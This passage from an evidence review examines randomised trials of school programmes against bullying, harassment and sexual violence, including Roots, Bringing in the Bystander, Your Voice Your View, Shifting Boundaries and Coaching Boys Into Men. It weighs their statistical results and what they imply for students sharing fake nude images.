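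Researchers have to leave out students with no eligible friend, because those students had no chance of gaining a trained one. When *Causal Inference Under Approximate Neighborhood Interference* (2019) applied a new statistical method to the five largest programme schools, its analysis of friends' influence covered only the 1,685 students with at least one eligible friend. A student with one eligible friend has about a 50% chance of having a trained friend, while a student with three has about an 88% chance. Students with more eligible friends would therefore be over-represented among those with a trained friend. To correct for this, researchers weight each student by one divided by the probability of the situation she ended up in. For a student with three eligible friends, the chance that the draw picked none of them was 12.5%, so a student in that situation counts eight times.

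### What changed, and for whom

The results look different depending on whether one compares schools or students within the programme schools.

| Outcome | Programme schools against comparison schools | Students with a referent friend in the group against others in programme schools |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary incidents | 25% lower, not significant | No fall |
| Talking with friends about reducing conflict | More | More |
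| Belief about how many students disapprove of conflict | No significant difference | More thought to disapprove |

The gap in beliefs could be large. In O'Sullivan's example, students in programme schools who had not talked with an influential group member typically thought that "a few" students disapproved of racial and ethnic jokes, while students who had talked with one thought about 75% did.

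Paluck suggested to CNN that the average for whole schools had not changed because a new campaign against conflict may have led students to conclude that conflict was a bigger problem than they had thought, which contact with group members then offset. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers offered it afterwards and did not test it. Another possible reason is that too few students had close contact with a referent to change the average.

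The trial leaves a gap in the theory behind Roots, which is that students behave better because they see that their peers disapprove of conflict. Across whole schools, recorded conflict may have fallen, but beliefs about norms did not change. Beliefs did change among the referents' friends, but those friends did not get into less trouble. With only about 0.2 incidents per student per year, though, even a real reduction among friends would be hard to detect. Still, the trial does not show that the change in beliefs caused any change in conduct.

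Later analyses of the same data had similar results. Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions*, looked at the effect of taking part or having a close friend who did. Students became more aware of conflict and more opposed to it, but the number of conflicts did not fall significantly. *Rerandomization and high-dimensional adjustment with assignment-dependent auxiliary variables under network interference* (2026) reports that, among 196 students, both those in the group and their friends were more likely to wear the wristband. This is weak evidence that students changed their minds, because group members gave out the wristbands and so their friends had more chances to get one.

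### The earlier experiment in one high school

Paluck and Shepherd's *The Salience of Social Referents* (2012) describes their earlier test of the idea in a Connecticut high school with 291 students. They used surveys to find influential students, who were either known across the whole school or at the centre of a clique, a group whose members are mostly friends with each other. They then randomly chose some of these influential students to prepare an assembly called Names Can Really Hurt Us, where the students performed skits and read essays about harassment they had experienced.

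The whole school could attend the assembly, so the researchers compared students with more and fewer ties to the performers. According to Goin's summary of the experiment, *Norms and Harassment in a Social Network*, students with more ties came to see harassment as less acceptable at the school, but their personal beliefs about it did not change. Norm theory predicts this result.

Behaviour also improved among students with more ties, as measured by disciplinary records, a staff survey and wristband sales. The larger New Jersey trial did not reproduce this for disciplinary incidents, so the Connecticut finding should be treated with caution. Clique leaders did more than widely known students to change their close friends' view of the norm. Their friends were also more likely to defend other students, while friends of the widely known students were more likely to buy a wristband.

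### Later versions of Roots

Taylor and colleagues report mixed results from two pilots in Indonesia. In South Sulawesi, average bullying perpetration fell by 29% and victimisation by 20%. In Central Java, bullying rose slightly, which the researchers thought might reflect greater awareness or local events.

A much larger trial, Grassroots, is under way in England and Wales, with a planned 100 schools and 60,000 pupils aged 11 to 14. The organisers aim to fill 75% of each group with referents, twice the highest share in New Jersey. If referents matter as much as the New Jersey results suggest, the effect should be large. The groups also spread their messages online. The main outcome is school attendance, but the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Grassroots Efficacy Trial* (2023), also lists cyberbullying. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Grassroots* page gave spring 2025 as the date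 for a first report but still showed no results in June 2026. The attendance follow-up is due in spring 2027.

### One year of incidents that adults recorded

The New Jersey trial lasted one school year. Green Dot's effect appeared only in its third year, so a longer trial of Roots might have found a larger effect, but it might equally have found that the effect disappeared once the posters came down. The US science funder NSF says the comparison schools could receive free training afterwards, which would have made later comparisons difficult.

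Students cannot improve disciplinary records by giving the approved answer, as they could with Green Dot's surveys. But an incident enters the records only if an adult learns of it and decides to record it. Staff knew whether their school had Roots, which may have made some more lenient or more alert. Students may also have moved their conflicts out of adults' sight, which would lower the numbers without reducing harm. When the British team tried Grassroots in three English schools, the quality of behaviour records varied so much that the evaluators wanted a better measure before relying on them, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Grassroots* page.

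The records also combine many kinds of conflict. Paluck includes sexual harassment along with rumours, fights and bullying, but the published result is a single total, so fights could have fallen while sexual harassment did not.

### Public disapproval and private chats

Roots depends on students seeing what other students do. A group member can give a wristband to someone who breaks up an argument in a corridor, but nobody notices when a student receives a fake nude of a classmate and deletes it. The programme therefore can't reward deletion, which is the most useful thing most recipients can do.

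Group chats are a partial exception because they have an audience. A referent who writes "this is disgusting, delete it" under an image shows disapproval publicly, as the posters did in the corridor, and may break the silence that makes other members think everyone approves. This only works if such a student is in the chat. If 6% of a school's students belonged to the group and chats formed at random, a chat with twelve members would have about a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and a chat with four members about 22%. Real chats form among friends, so some would contain several group members and others none. The Connecticut results suggest that a school should recruit clique leaders, since they are more likely to be in the small chats and had more influence on whether friends defended others.

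Public posters could still help before an image exists, if they show a student who is tempted to make one that people he admires would despise it. But Roots groups choose their own topics and may not choose this one. If they do, the campaign could backfire in the way Paluck suspected in New Jersey.

O'Sullivan also reports that students often disliked classmates who intervened in conflicts or told teachers. A referent can probably withstand some of that dislike, but a less secure student may not risk it. This is a reason to have well-connected students speak first and to let everyone else report anonymously.

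A school that tried this could not judge it by disciplinary records, the measure used in New Jersey, because more reporting could make the problem appear worse even as incidents fell. Suppose a programme prevented a quarter of incidents and raised the share that targets reported to the school from 23%, the figure in Thorn's 2024 survey, to 35%. For every 100 incidents before, there would now be 75, but the number on record would rise from 23 to 26.

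## Lessons, posters and building changes: three trials with mixed results

Green Dot and Roots relied on a small group of trained students to influence everyone else. Three other programmes addressed the wider student body more directly. Bringing in the Bystander taught whole classes, Your Voice Your View combined lessons with posters about what students at the school believed, and Shifting Boundaries compared lessons with changes in how adults ran the building. The trials of Bringing in the Bystander and Your Voice Your View each produced one statistically significant reduction in abuse out of twelve tests. The strongest results came from the building changes in Shifting Boundaries, which depended more on supervision and school rules than on peer norms.

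### Bringing in the Bystander: seven lessons

Staff at the University of New Hampshire created Bringing in the Bystander for college students in the early 2000s and later adapted it for high schools. The high school version has seven class sessions of about 45 minutes, usually led by a man and a woman. Three sessions cover stalking, sexual harassment, sexual assault and dating violence, mostly by looking at how the media portray them. Two more explain what a bystander can do and how to recognise abuse, and the last two teach students to step in safely. School staff attend a separate one-hour workshop.

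Edwards, Banyard and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Bystander-Focused Interpersonal Violence Prevention Program with High School Students*, randomly assigned 26 schools in northern New England to the programme or a comparison group. One school withdrew before the first survey, so the analysis covers 2,403 students from the other 25 schools, 1,081 of whom took the lessons. The students answered questions before the programme and again about two months and about a year after it.

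The researchers combined sexual harassment with stalking, and sexual assault with dating violence, and measured perpetration and victimisation separately. Some questions covered the past two months and others the past year, for twelve comparisons in all. The percentages are estimates from their statistical model. The odds ratio compares the change in the two groups, and a figure above 1 means the programme group improved more.

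| Outcome | Period asked about | Follow-up | Comparison group, before and after | Programme group, before and after | Odds ratio (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or stalking, committed | 2 months | 2 months | 6.7% → 7.7% | 8.2% → 5.8% | 1.68 (0.02) |
| | 2 months | 1 year | 6.7% → 5.6% | 8.2% → 5.3% | 1.33 (0.28) |
| | 1 year | 1 year | 9.2% → 8.2% | 11.8% → 7.4% | 1.51 (0.07) |
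| Assault or dating violence, committed | 2 months | 2 months | 8.2% → 9.2% | 9.8% → 8.9% | 1.26 (0.20) |
| | 2 months | 1 year | 8.2% → 5.7% | 9.8% → 6.0% | 1.16 (0.46) |
| | 1 year | 1 year | 14.1% → 10.0% | 16.3% → 10.6% | 1.12 (0.47) |
| Harassment or stalking, suffered | 2 months | 2 months | 27.4% → 26.3% | 27.7% → 25.5% | 1.07 (0.60) |
| | 2 months | 1 year | 27.4% → 24.9% | 27.7% → 23.0% | 1.14 (0.44) |
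| | 1 year | 1 year | 36.5% → 33.2% | 39.6% → 30.4% | 1.34 (0.06) |
| Assault or dating violence, suffered | 2 months | 2 months | 14.6% → 9.8% | 15.9% → 9.5% | 1.15 (0.37) |
| | 2 months | 1 year | 14.6% → 13.8% | 15.9% → 13.8% | 1.11 (0.60) |
| | 1 year | 1 year | 22.8% → 19.5% | 27.1% → 21.3% | 1.12 (0.40) |

All twelve ratios favour the programme, but the programme group also started with more abuse on every measure, so it had more room to improve. A group that starts unusually high by chance tends to move back towards the average even without lessons. At the end, students who took the lessons still reported slightly more past-year sexual assault and dating violence than the comparison group, both as perpetrators and as victims.

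### Why the researchers and CrimeSolutions disagree

Edwards and colleagues report "reductions in some forms of violence". CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's review service, rated the same trial "No Effects", a label it has since renamed "Ineffective". The two verdicts rely on different results from the trial. The only statistically significant result was the drop in harassment and stalking perpetration two months after the lessons. CrimeSolutions considered only the past-year questions in the one-year survey, where no result was significant, although those for harassment and stalking came close.

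The one-year result is better described as "unproven" than "ineffective". Only 1,172 of the 2,403 students remained in the analysis by then. A trial of that size can reliably detect only a drop in perpetration of roughly half or more, from 8% to about 4%, and clustering raises that threshold. It would probably have missed a reduction of a fifth, like Green Dot's.

The two-month result is not strong either. If the lessons did nothing and the twelve tests were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one p-value this low. Students with a history of violence were also less likely to complete the surveys, so the trial provides less evidence about the group whose behaviour matters most.

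The lessons did little to change how bystanders behaved. Of 18 comparisons of how students responded to incidents they had witnessed, one was significant, which is about what chance would produce. Two months after the programme, 74% of the students who had taken the lessons had talked to a hurt friend, compared with 65% of the others. A year later the figures were 62% and 66%.

Students who had taken the lessons were no more likely than the comparison group to get help for a friend. At two months, the rate was 44% in both groups. At one year, it was 46% in the programme group and 58% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Edwards and colleagues also point out that students often have to decide whether to step in online, and that the study's questions did not capture these situations well.

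Attitudes changed more clearly. After a year, students who had taken the lessons still knew more about abuse and were less likely to deny that it concerned them (a standardised difference of 0.24), but their extra empathy for victims had faded. The score for perceived barriers to helping, such as "I might get made fun of or picked on if I help", rose more in the programme group (from 48.8 to 53.2) than in the comparison group (from 48.3 to 51.0), although the researchers describe a reduction in these barriers. Unless they reversed the scale, the lessons made students slightly more worried about stepping in, at least for the first two months.

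The effect on past-year harassment and stalking perpetration was stronger among younger students and heterosexual students, but it did not differ by gender, race or poverty. This gives weak support to teaching the lessons early in high school, because the effect for all students was not significant and testing several subgroups will often turn up a difference by chance.

### Your Voice Your View: how to make a norm poster

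Unlike Bringing in the Bystander, Your Voice Your View, a programme from the Rhode Island rape crisis centre Day One, showed students what their own classmates thought. In the opening workshop, tenth-graders answered questions about sexual violence on anonymous handheld clickers and saw the class's answers straight away. After the workshops, posters showed the views of the whole school.

The procedure for the posters, as Orchowski, Malone and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Preventing sexual violence among high school students through norms correction*, is simple enough for a school to copy:

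1. Ask all students, anonymously, how far they agree with eleven statements, such as "I would believe someone who says they were sexually assaulted."
2. Ask the same students what percentage of the school would agree with each statement.
3. For each statement, subtract the average guess from the percentage who really agree.
4. Print the statements with the widest gaps, as long as the true figure is a positive one.

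Posters featured statements that many more students agreed with than their peers guessed. For example, a statement with 92% agreement and an average guess of 60% would go on a poster, but one with 75% agreement and an average guess of 70% would not, because there is little to correct. One poster told students that 92% of their school believed that bystanders "can take steps to prevent sexual violence". It also gave the number of students who had answered and the number who said they had answered honestly. The percentages came only from the second group. Two posters hung for two weeks before another two replaced them, so that students would keep noticing them.

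A wide gap can come from guessing as well as from false beliefs. Some students have no idea what the rest of the school thinks and write down 50%. If half the students know that the true figure is 92% and the other half guess 50%, the average answer is 71%, which leaves a gap of 21 points even though nobody firmly believes that the school is divided. A poster might still be useful to the students who were guessing, but it may change their behaviour less than if they had been confidently wrong. A school could tell guesses from firm beliefs by asking students how sure they are.

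The choice of statement also matters. Almost everyone can agree that bystanders "can take steps", so a student who reads this learns little about whether her friends would support her if she acted. A statement such as "I would respect a classmate who reported this" more directly addresses the fear that they wouldn't, provided most students agree with it.

### What the Your Voice Your View trial found

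The programme consisted of four 50-minute workshops, a 20-minute session for teachers and the four weeks of posters. Three workshops covered norms, consent and practice in stepping in. In the other workshop, boys and girls met separately, with boys discussing masculinity and pressure to have sex, and girls discussing how to recognise and resist a risky situation. Outside raters who observed 179 sessions found that the leaders delivered about 92% of the planned content, so poor delivery is unlikely to explain weak results.

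The researchers paired 26 schools in the north-eastern United States by size and type and tossed a coin to decide which would get the programme. Fourteen schools received it and twelve went on a waiting list. An average of 57% of students in the programme schools qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, against 31% in the others, and the researchers adjusted for this difference. The first survey had 2,685 tenth-grade respondents, the two-month survey 2,000 and the six-month survey 2,143. Students created codes so that researchers could link their answers over time, but the matching largely failed, so the analysis compares schools rather than following individuals.

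The ratios below compare programme schools with comparison schools on how much they changed since the first survey. A ratio below 1 means the change was better in the programme schools.

| Reported events | Two months (95% interval) | Six months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted intercourse, suffered | 0.49 (0.21–1.17) | 0.33 (0.14–0.76) |
| Unwanted sexual contact, suffered | 0.97 (0.44–2.18) | 0.75 (0.34–1.65) |
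| Both kinds, suffered | 0.73 (0.34–1.57) | 0.53 (0.25–1.13) |
| Unwanted intercourse, committed | 0.16 (0.02–1.13) | 0.66 (0.10–4.44) |
| Unwanted sexual contact, committed | 0.43 (0.07–2.55) | 2.30 (0.43–12.21) |
| Both kinds, committed | 0.25 (0.04–1.50) | 1.24 (0.23–6.64) |

The only significant result is that reports of unwanted intercourse rose less in the programme schools. The rate at six months was 2.7 times the starting rate there and 8.1 times in the comparison schools, a ratio of 0.33. But the programme schools started with a 59% higher rate, a difference that may well be chance. When Orchowski and colleagues compared the two groups directly at six months, the ratio was 0.52, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.32. The data therefore suggest fewer assaults in the programme schools, but the 0.33 depends a good deal on the different starting rates. If the programme had no effect and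 the twelve tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 11%.

The trial found no detectable effect on perpetration, but its estimate is too imprecise to show that there was none. The interval of 0.23 to 6.64 is compatible with anything from a 77% fall to a more than sixfold rise. The data count against a near-total elimination of sexual violence, which nobody expected, but they cannot rule out a reduction like the one in Green Dot's fourth year, when the ratio was 0.79, or an increase of the same size. For a ratio of 0.79 to reach significance, the estimate would have to be about seven times as precise, which would take roughly fifty times as much data.

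The interval is so wide because few students admit sexual violence, so a handful of answers can change a school's total. Comparing changes also makes the result less precise, since it combines the uncertainty of the before and after rates in both groups. A trial with 26 schools can still be useful when the outcome is more common.

### Why the reported rates rose in both groups

Reports of abuse appeared to rise sharply in both groups of schools. In the comparison schools, the yearly rate of perpetration was 28 times as high at two months as in the first survey. Most of this increase is probably due to the different periods the surveys asked about. The first survey covered the past twelve months, while the later ones covered two months and four months. The researchers converted everything to a yearly rate, which in effect multiplied the two-month answers by six and the four-month answers by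 three.

That conversion works only if students place events correctly in time. People often remember events as more recent than they were, so a student may count an assault from last summer as part of the past two months. If every student had ignored the period they were asked about and given the same answers each time, the calculated rate would have been six times the starting rate at two months and three times at six months. The victimisation rates in the programme schools were very close to this, at 6.2 and 3.3 times the starting rate. In the comparison schools they were 8.6 and 6.2 times as high, so misdated events cannot fully explain the rise there.

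Orchowski and colleagues suggest two real causes for the rise: more students become sexually active at this age, and assaults may be more common during term, when students see each other daily. Whatever caused the rise, both groups answered the same questions at the same times, so comparing them is still reasonable. The rise itself is weak evidence that abuse became more common. A school that surveys its own students should keep the recall period the same every time, or it may wrongly conclude that a harmless programme increased abuse.

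The trial also can't show whether the posters had any effect, because every programme school had both posters and workshops. The published results cover only abuse, not whether students' guesses about each other became more accurate. Staff interviewed at eight of the programme schools for *School partner perspectives on the implementation of the Your Voice Your View* (Orchowski, Paszek and colleagues, 2023) saw an advantage in having an outside team lead the sessions rather than their own teachers. Using an outside team would add to a school's cost of repeating the programme.

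### Shifting Boundaries: lessons against building changes

Of the three trials, only Shifting Boundaries tested the parts of a programme separately. Bruce Taylor, Nan Stein and their colleagues ran it in 30 New York City middle schools in 2009–10, with 2,655 students in grades 6 and 7. According to CrimeSolutions, six schools received only lessons, eight only building changes, seven both, and nine neither.

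The lessons were six sessions on personal boundaries, the law, the consequences of abuse and the role of bystanders. The building changes ran for the same six to ten weeks and had three parts:

- Students marked on a plan of the school where they felt unsafe, and the school sent more staff or security officers to those places.
- Staff could issue a Respecting Boundaries Agreement, a temporary order that told one student to stay away from another.
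- Posters encouraged students to recognise abuse and report it to staff.

The posters differed from those in Your Voice Your View because they told students what to do about abuse, not what their classmates believed.

Lessons alone had no significant effect on sexual harassment or sexual violence. The table gives results from *Shifting Boundaries* (2013) for the other two groups of schools about six months after the programme, compared with schools that received nothing. It shows odds ratios for the share of students and rate ratios for the number of incidents.

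| Outcome | Building changes only | Building changes and lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of students who suffered sexual harassment | 2.07 | No significant difference |
| Incidents of harassment suffered | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Incidents of harassment committed | 0.66 | No significant difference |
| Share who suffered sexual violence by peers | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Share who committed sexual violence against peers | 0.53 | 0.52 |
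| Share who suffered sexual violence by a dating partner | 0.50 | No significant difference |

These effects are large for a few weeks of posters, maps and extra supervision, but the researchers overstate them by describing an odds ratio of 0.53 as a 47% reduction in prevalence. It is a 47% reduction in the odds. If 30% of students in the comparison schools had committed such an act, an odds ratio of 0.53 would lower the share to about 19%, a 38% reduction. "Sexual violence" is also a broad term here. School officials objected to explicit questions for children this young, so the survey used two items, one of which covered being pushed, grabbed or kicked in the private parts.

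The strangest result is in the top row of the table. In schools with building changes only, the odds of reporting any sexual harassment doubled, yet students reported 30% fewer incidents. These can both be true if posters taught students to count a single crude remark as harassment, which would add many people with one incident each, while students who had suffered repeated harassment suffered less of it. The researchers favour this explanation, but they also mention that eighth-graders, who were not part of the programme, could have been responsible for some of the harassment.

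There were other results like this. *Shifting Boundaries*, Taylor and Stein's two-page summary of the trial, acknowledges three "anomalous results" that were still under review, including a fall in the frequency of peer violence alongside a rise in the share of students involved. CPEDV's *Shifting Boundaries* page also lists an increase in total peer violence, both suffered and committed, in the schools with building changes only. Greater awareness might lead victims to report more, but it less readily explains why more students admitted committing violence. With only six to nine schools in each group, one or two unusual schools could also have produced some of the odd results and some of the good ones.

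The summary also overstates one finding by saying that both the building changes alone and the combined programme reduced harassment, suffered and committed, by 26% to 34%. In the full results, students committed significantly less harassment only in schools that made the building changes without the lessons. CrimeSolutions, which looked only at the combined programme, also found no significant effect on harassment committed, but it still rates Shifting Boundaries "Promising" because peer violence fell.

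CrimeSolutions also reports that the combined programme did not significantly change students' attitudes to dating violence or their intentions to step in as bystanders. By contrast, Bringing in the Bystander shifted attitudes but showed little sign of a lasting change in behaviour. The most likely explanation is that Shifting Boundaries worked mainly because adults stood in the right corridors and students faced a quick, specific consequence. However, Taylor and Stein found that students in schools with only building changes became more willing to step in, for example by telling a teacher. Even so, the trial provides stronger evidence for supervision and clear rules than for changing norms.

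It also offers only indirect evidence about images. The harassment survey included a question about whether anyone had shown or left sexual pictures or messages about the student, but the researchers published only one total for all kinds of harassment. Moving a teacher to a stairwell could reduce groping there without affecting what students send each other.

In a later trial, the researchers assigned 23 New York schools to different amounts of the programme. Delivering it to one grade reduced peer and dating violence as much as delivering it to several. This suggests that a school could start with one grade, but the trial did not repeat the original comparison with schools that received nothing.

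### Norm posters against bullying

None of these trials isolates the effect of telling students what their classmates think. The best-known attempt to do so concerns bullying. For *Using Social Norms to Reduce Bullying* (2011), H. Wesley Perkins, David Craig and Jessica Perkins surveyed students in five New Jersey middle schools, who greatly overestimated how many of their peers bullied others or approved of bullying. The schools then put up posters with the true figures.

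In the next survey, students' estimates were more accurate, fewer students reported bullying or being bullied, and more supported telling adults about it. In the school where most students remembered the posters, the bullying measures fell by about 17% to 35% over a year and a half. The link with recall is consistent with the posters working, but there were no comparison schools, so the falls might reflect other anti-bullying work or a general trend. Energetic staff might also have both made the posters more memorable and reduced bullying in other ways. The result is promising but still needs to be tested in a randomised trial.

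A small South African experiment with 282 teenage boys used random assignment. The programme corrected boys' mistaken beliefs about their peers' risky behaviour and also involved their teachers and friends. According to *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Preliminary Efficacy of Schools Championing Safe South Africa* (2025), the share of boys in the programme who reported any completed act of sexual violence fell from 71% to 55% after one month. By six months it was back to 68%, no longer significantly different from the start. The share reporting attempted acts fell from 49% to 25%, then rose to 43%. Almost every boy stayed in the study, so dropouts do not explain the pattern. Either the effect wore off, or the boys gave more acceptable answers while the sessions were fresh in their minds.

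NAB IT! (Norms and Bystander Intervention Training) is closer to what an American high school might use against image abuse, because it addresses bullying and sexual harassment together. It combines a poster-style norms campaign with training for students their peers see as opinion leaders. It has been tested only in pilots so far. *Bystander Intervention in Bullying and Sexual Harassment Training* (Nickerson, Manges and colleagues, 2024) tested the training on 27 of these students by comparing each student's answers over time. With so few students and no comparison group, the study can show whether the training is practical but not whether it reduces harassment.

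The norms campaign ran for seven weeks in one suburban school. Livingston, Bellavia and colleagues (2024) then held focus groups with 28 students, reported in *Shifting perspectives*. The campaign had started conversations, especially about sexual harassment, and students liked its positive tone. But some did not believe the messages, which did not match what they saw around them. They also wanted more practice in what to do, and more action from teachers and administrators.

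Teachers in the Your Voice Your View schools learned that such disbelief may mean the poster is correcting a mistake. That is sometimes true, but students may also be right that a survey makes their school look better than it is, because people tend to give the approved answer even in anonymous surveys. The two cases call for different responses, and disbelief alone doesn't show a school which one it is dealing with. Asking about specific behaviour and showing students how the survey worked would at least give doubters something to check.

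### When a norm message backfires

Experiments outside schools support the worry that an alarming figure can make a behaviour look normal. Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran one in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood (*Managing Social Norms for Persuasive Impact*, 2006). The researchers left marked pieces along the paths and varied the signs. Visitors stole about 8% of the pieces when the signs carried a complaint that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when the signs carried only a request not to take any. The complaint was true and disapproving, but visitors also learned from it that theft was common.

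Accurate figures can have this effect even when they are not alarming. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Wesley Schultz and colleagues told Californian households how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but households that had used less than average began to use more. This increase largely disappeared when the researchers added a smiling face to low users' messages to show approval. In the terms used for student norms, the average was a descriptive norm and the face was an injunctive one.

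These experiments concern wood and electricity, so they do not show how large the danger is with sexual abuse, which most people condemn far more strongly. But a school could easily make the same mistake, particularly about reporting. An assembly speaker who wants more students to come forward might quote Common Sense Media's finding that only 13% of the teens it asked felt able to talk to school staff. A student who was about to do so would then learn that hardly anyone does. If the school's own survey shows that most students would support a friend who reported an image, announcing that result is safer. If it shows that most would not, the school should leave the result off its posters and find out why students do not trust the adults.

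## Coaching Boys Into Men: reaching boys through their sports coaches

Green Dot taught boys and girls together, and it significantly reduced perpetration only among girls. That is a problem if boys make most of the fake nudes, which is likely but poorly documented. The few respondents in Thorn's 2024 survey who had made fake nudes mostly made them of females, but that doesn't show the makers were boys, because girls can make fakes of other girls. The evidence is also mixed on whether girls are targeted more often than boys.

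A programme for boys may therefore have to deal with boys who make fakes of each other as well as of girls. Coaching Boys Into Men, the best-tested programme of this kind in American schools, is mainly about how boys treat girls.

### Fifteen minutes a week at practice

The US nonprofit Futures Without Violence developed the programme after a national poll in 2000, in which many men said nobody had ever asked them to help prevent domestic violence. The National Conference on Health & Domestic Violence's *Coaching Boys Into Men* (2012), a set of slides from the developer and the lead researcher, says the programme uses coaches because they often see things that parents miss and because boys listen to them.

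According to CrimeSolutions' *Coaching Boys Into Men (Middle School)*, an advocate, often from a rape crisis centre, trains the coaches for an hour and then supports them through the season. Each coach receives 12 cards with prompts for a weekly 15-minute talk, about three hours in total. Coaches use the talks to teach respectful language and behaviour, challenge homophobia and exaggerated ideas of manliness, and encourage boys to step in when teammates are abusive. Between talks, they look for "teachable moments", such as a crude remark in practice.

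Athletes can also sign a pledge to "publicly denounce violence against women and girls", and coaches can invite the crowd to recite it at half-time. Like the Roots posters, this makes disapproval visible, but here an adult starts it. The theory is that boys will copy a coach they respect and that other students will then copy the athletes, who often have high status at school.

### The high school trial

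The physician Elizabeth Miller led a trial in 16 high schools in Sacramento, California, from 2009 to 2011. The researchers randomly assigned half of the schools to the programme. *Coaching Boys into Men* (Miller, Tancredi and colleagues, 2012) reports on 2,006 male athletes, 1,798 of whom answered a second survey three months later, at the end of the season. The one-year analysis covered 1,513 athletes in grades 9 to 11.

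The table shows how much more the average score changed in the programme schools than in the comparison schools. A positive number is an improvement in the first four rows, and a negative number is an improvement in the last two.

| Outcome | End of season (95% interval) | One year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to step in (primary) | 0.12 (0.003 to 0.24) | 0.04 (−0.07 to 0.16) |
| Recognising abuse (primary) | Not significant | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |
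| Gender attitudes (primary) | Not significant | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.04) |
| Stepping in | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.38) | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |
| Laughing along or saying nothing | – | −0.41 (−0.72 to −0.10) |
| Abuse of dating partners | Not significant | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.03) |

*Using a domestic and sexual violence prevention advocate*, a later paper by Jaime, Stocking and colleagues, used the same questions and explains the scoring. Athletes rated their intentions on a five-point scale, so a difference of 0.12 is small. The abuse score counted how many of ten kinds of abusive behaviour a boy admitted to committing in the past three months, so the one-year result means about 15 fewer admissions per 100 athletes.

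The results at the two dates are hard to reconcile. At the end of the season, athletes in the programme schools stepped in more, but abuse had not fallen significantly. A year later, that increase had disappeared, and abuse was lower. One possible explanation is that abuse becomes less rewarding when teammates stop laughing at it, even if nobody objects aloud. That would matter for group chats, where a few laughing replies can make a fake nude seem acceptable. But the researchers did not show that less laughter caused less abuse, and none of the three primary outcomes differed significantly at one year.

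At the end of the season, the reduction in dating violence was not significant, but Miller and colleagues already called the programme a promising way to reduce it. The later result supports that claim better, though it relies on the boys' own reports and one of the trial's authors worked for the developer.

### The middle school trial

Miller's team then tested the programme on younger boys in Pennsylvania. *An Athletic Coach-Delivered Middle School Gender Violence Prevention Program* (2020) covers 973 athletes aged 11 to 14 in 41 schools, and 86% of the athletes were still in the study after a year. The primary outcome this time was stepping in. Boys on the programme teams stepped in about 50% more, both at the end of the season (relative risk 1.51, interval 1.06 to 2.16) and a year later (1.53, interval 1.10 to 2.12). They were also slightly better at recognising abuse, but their gender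 attitudes and intentions to step in were no different.

The survey listed nine abusive behaviours and asked boys which they had seen among their friends. For each of these, they could tick helpful responses, such as telling the friend in private that it was not okay or talking to the coach. Boys who noticed more abuse therefore had more chances to raise their score. Since the programme also improved recognition of abuse, some of the increase may come from boys noticing more incidents rather than responding to a larger share of them.

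Among boys who had ever dated, those on teams in the programme had 76% lower odds of reporting recent abuse after a year (odds ratio 0.24, confidence interval 0.09 to 0.65). Yet CrimeSolutions rates the middle school programme "Ineffective", based on a combined score for dating abuse, sexual harassment and sexual abuse by phone or online that did not differ significantly between the groups. A second analysis of the same athletes also found no significant difference in dating abuse, sexual harassment or sexual assault.

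The favourable result depends on a small number of boys. About two-thirds of the athletes said they were dating, according to the Pittsburgh radio station WESA, which would leave roughly 280 dating athletes in each group after a year. If, for example, 8% of those in the comparison group had abused a partner, that would be about 22 boys, and an odds ratio of 0.24 would mean about 6 in the programme group. A few dishonest answers could change the result considerably.

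The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers randomly assigned 52 schools, but nine then withdrew, and 14 programme teams and 24 comparison teams declined to take part. Before the programme, 8.9% of boys in the programme group and 5.1% in the comparison group reported dating abuse. The analysis adjusted for earlier behaviour, but it could not adjust for every difference between coaches who agreed to take part and those who refused. The evidence that boys stepped in more is fairly good, but it remains uncertain whether they abused girls less. The trial had too few reported cases to justify the label "Ineffective".

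Some additional analyses were more favourable to the programme. The combined abuse score improved significantly when the researchers accounted for how many cards each coach had delivered. But they did not randomise how many cards coaches delivered, and organised coaches may have better-behaved teams anyway. Delivery was probably uneven, since the second survey came only four to six weeks after the first, too soon for coaches to have given all 12 weekly talks.

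### What these trials asked about images

Unlike Green Dot, these trials asked boys directly about sharing sexual images. The list of ten abusive behaviours included whether a boy had "showed friends or posted pictures of them naked or doing something sexual", where "them" meant only people he was dating or had dated. The middle school survey added eight questions about sexual abuse by phone or online, again only about a female partner. Neither measure would have counted a boy who circulated a fake nude of a classmate he had never dated.

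The published totals also combine image sharing with other behaviour, including name-calling and threats, so they don't show whether the programme reduced image sharing itself. There is even less evidence that it would protect boys from each other. An exploratory analysis in the middle schools found no significant effect on homophobic teasing.

### Manhood 2.0: eighteen hours without a clear benefit

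More teaching does not necessarily produce a larger effect. Manhood 2.0, an American version of a Brazilian programme, gave groups of 8 to 12 boys and young men six three-hour sessions on gender norms, healthy relationships, sexuality and bystander intervention, plus material on social media and pornography. *Effect of a Community-Based Gender Norms Program on Sexual Violence Perpetration* (Miller, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of the programme with 866 participants aged 13 to 19 in poor neighbourhoods of Pittsburgh. The researchers randomly assigned 20 neighbourhoods and one central site to Manhood 2.0 or a job-readiness course.

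The table compares participants' answers before the programme with their answers about nine months after it. An odds ratio above 1 means more abuse in the Manhood 2.0 group after statistical adjustment.

| Abuse committed | Manhood 2.0 | Job training | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sexual violence or partner abuse (primary) | 64% → 52% | 53% → 41% | 1.32 (0.86–2.01) |
| Sexual harassment | 51% → 41% | 44% → 34% | 1.21 (0.80–1.84) |
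| Sexual abuse by phone or online | 25% → 26% | 25% → 16% | 1.71 (1.04–2.82) |

The primary measure fell by 12 percentage points in both groups, so Manhood 2.0 showed no advantage. Without a group that took no course, the study cannot show whether the courses caused the declines. More than a quarter of participants missed the final survey, and those with a juvenile justice record were especially likely to drop out.

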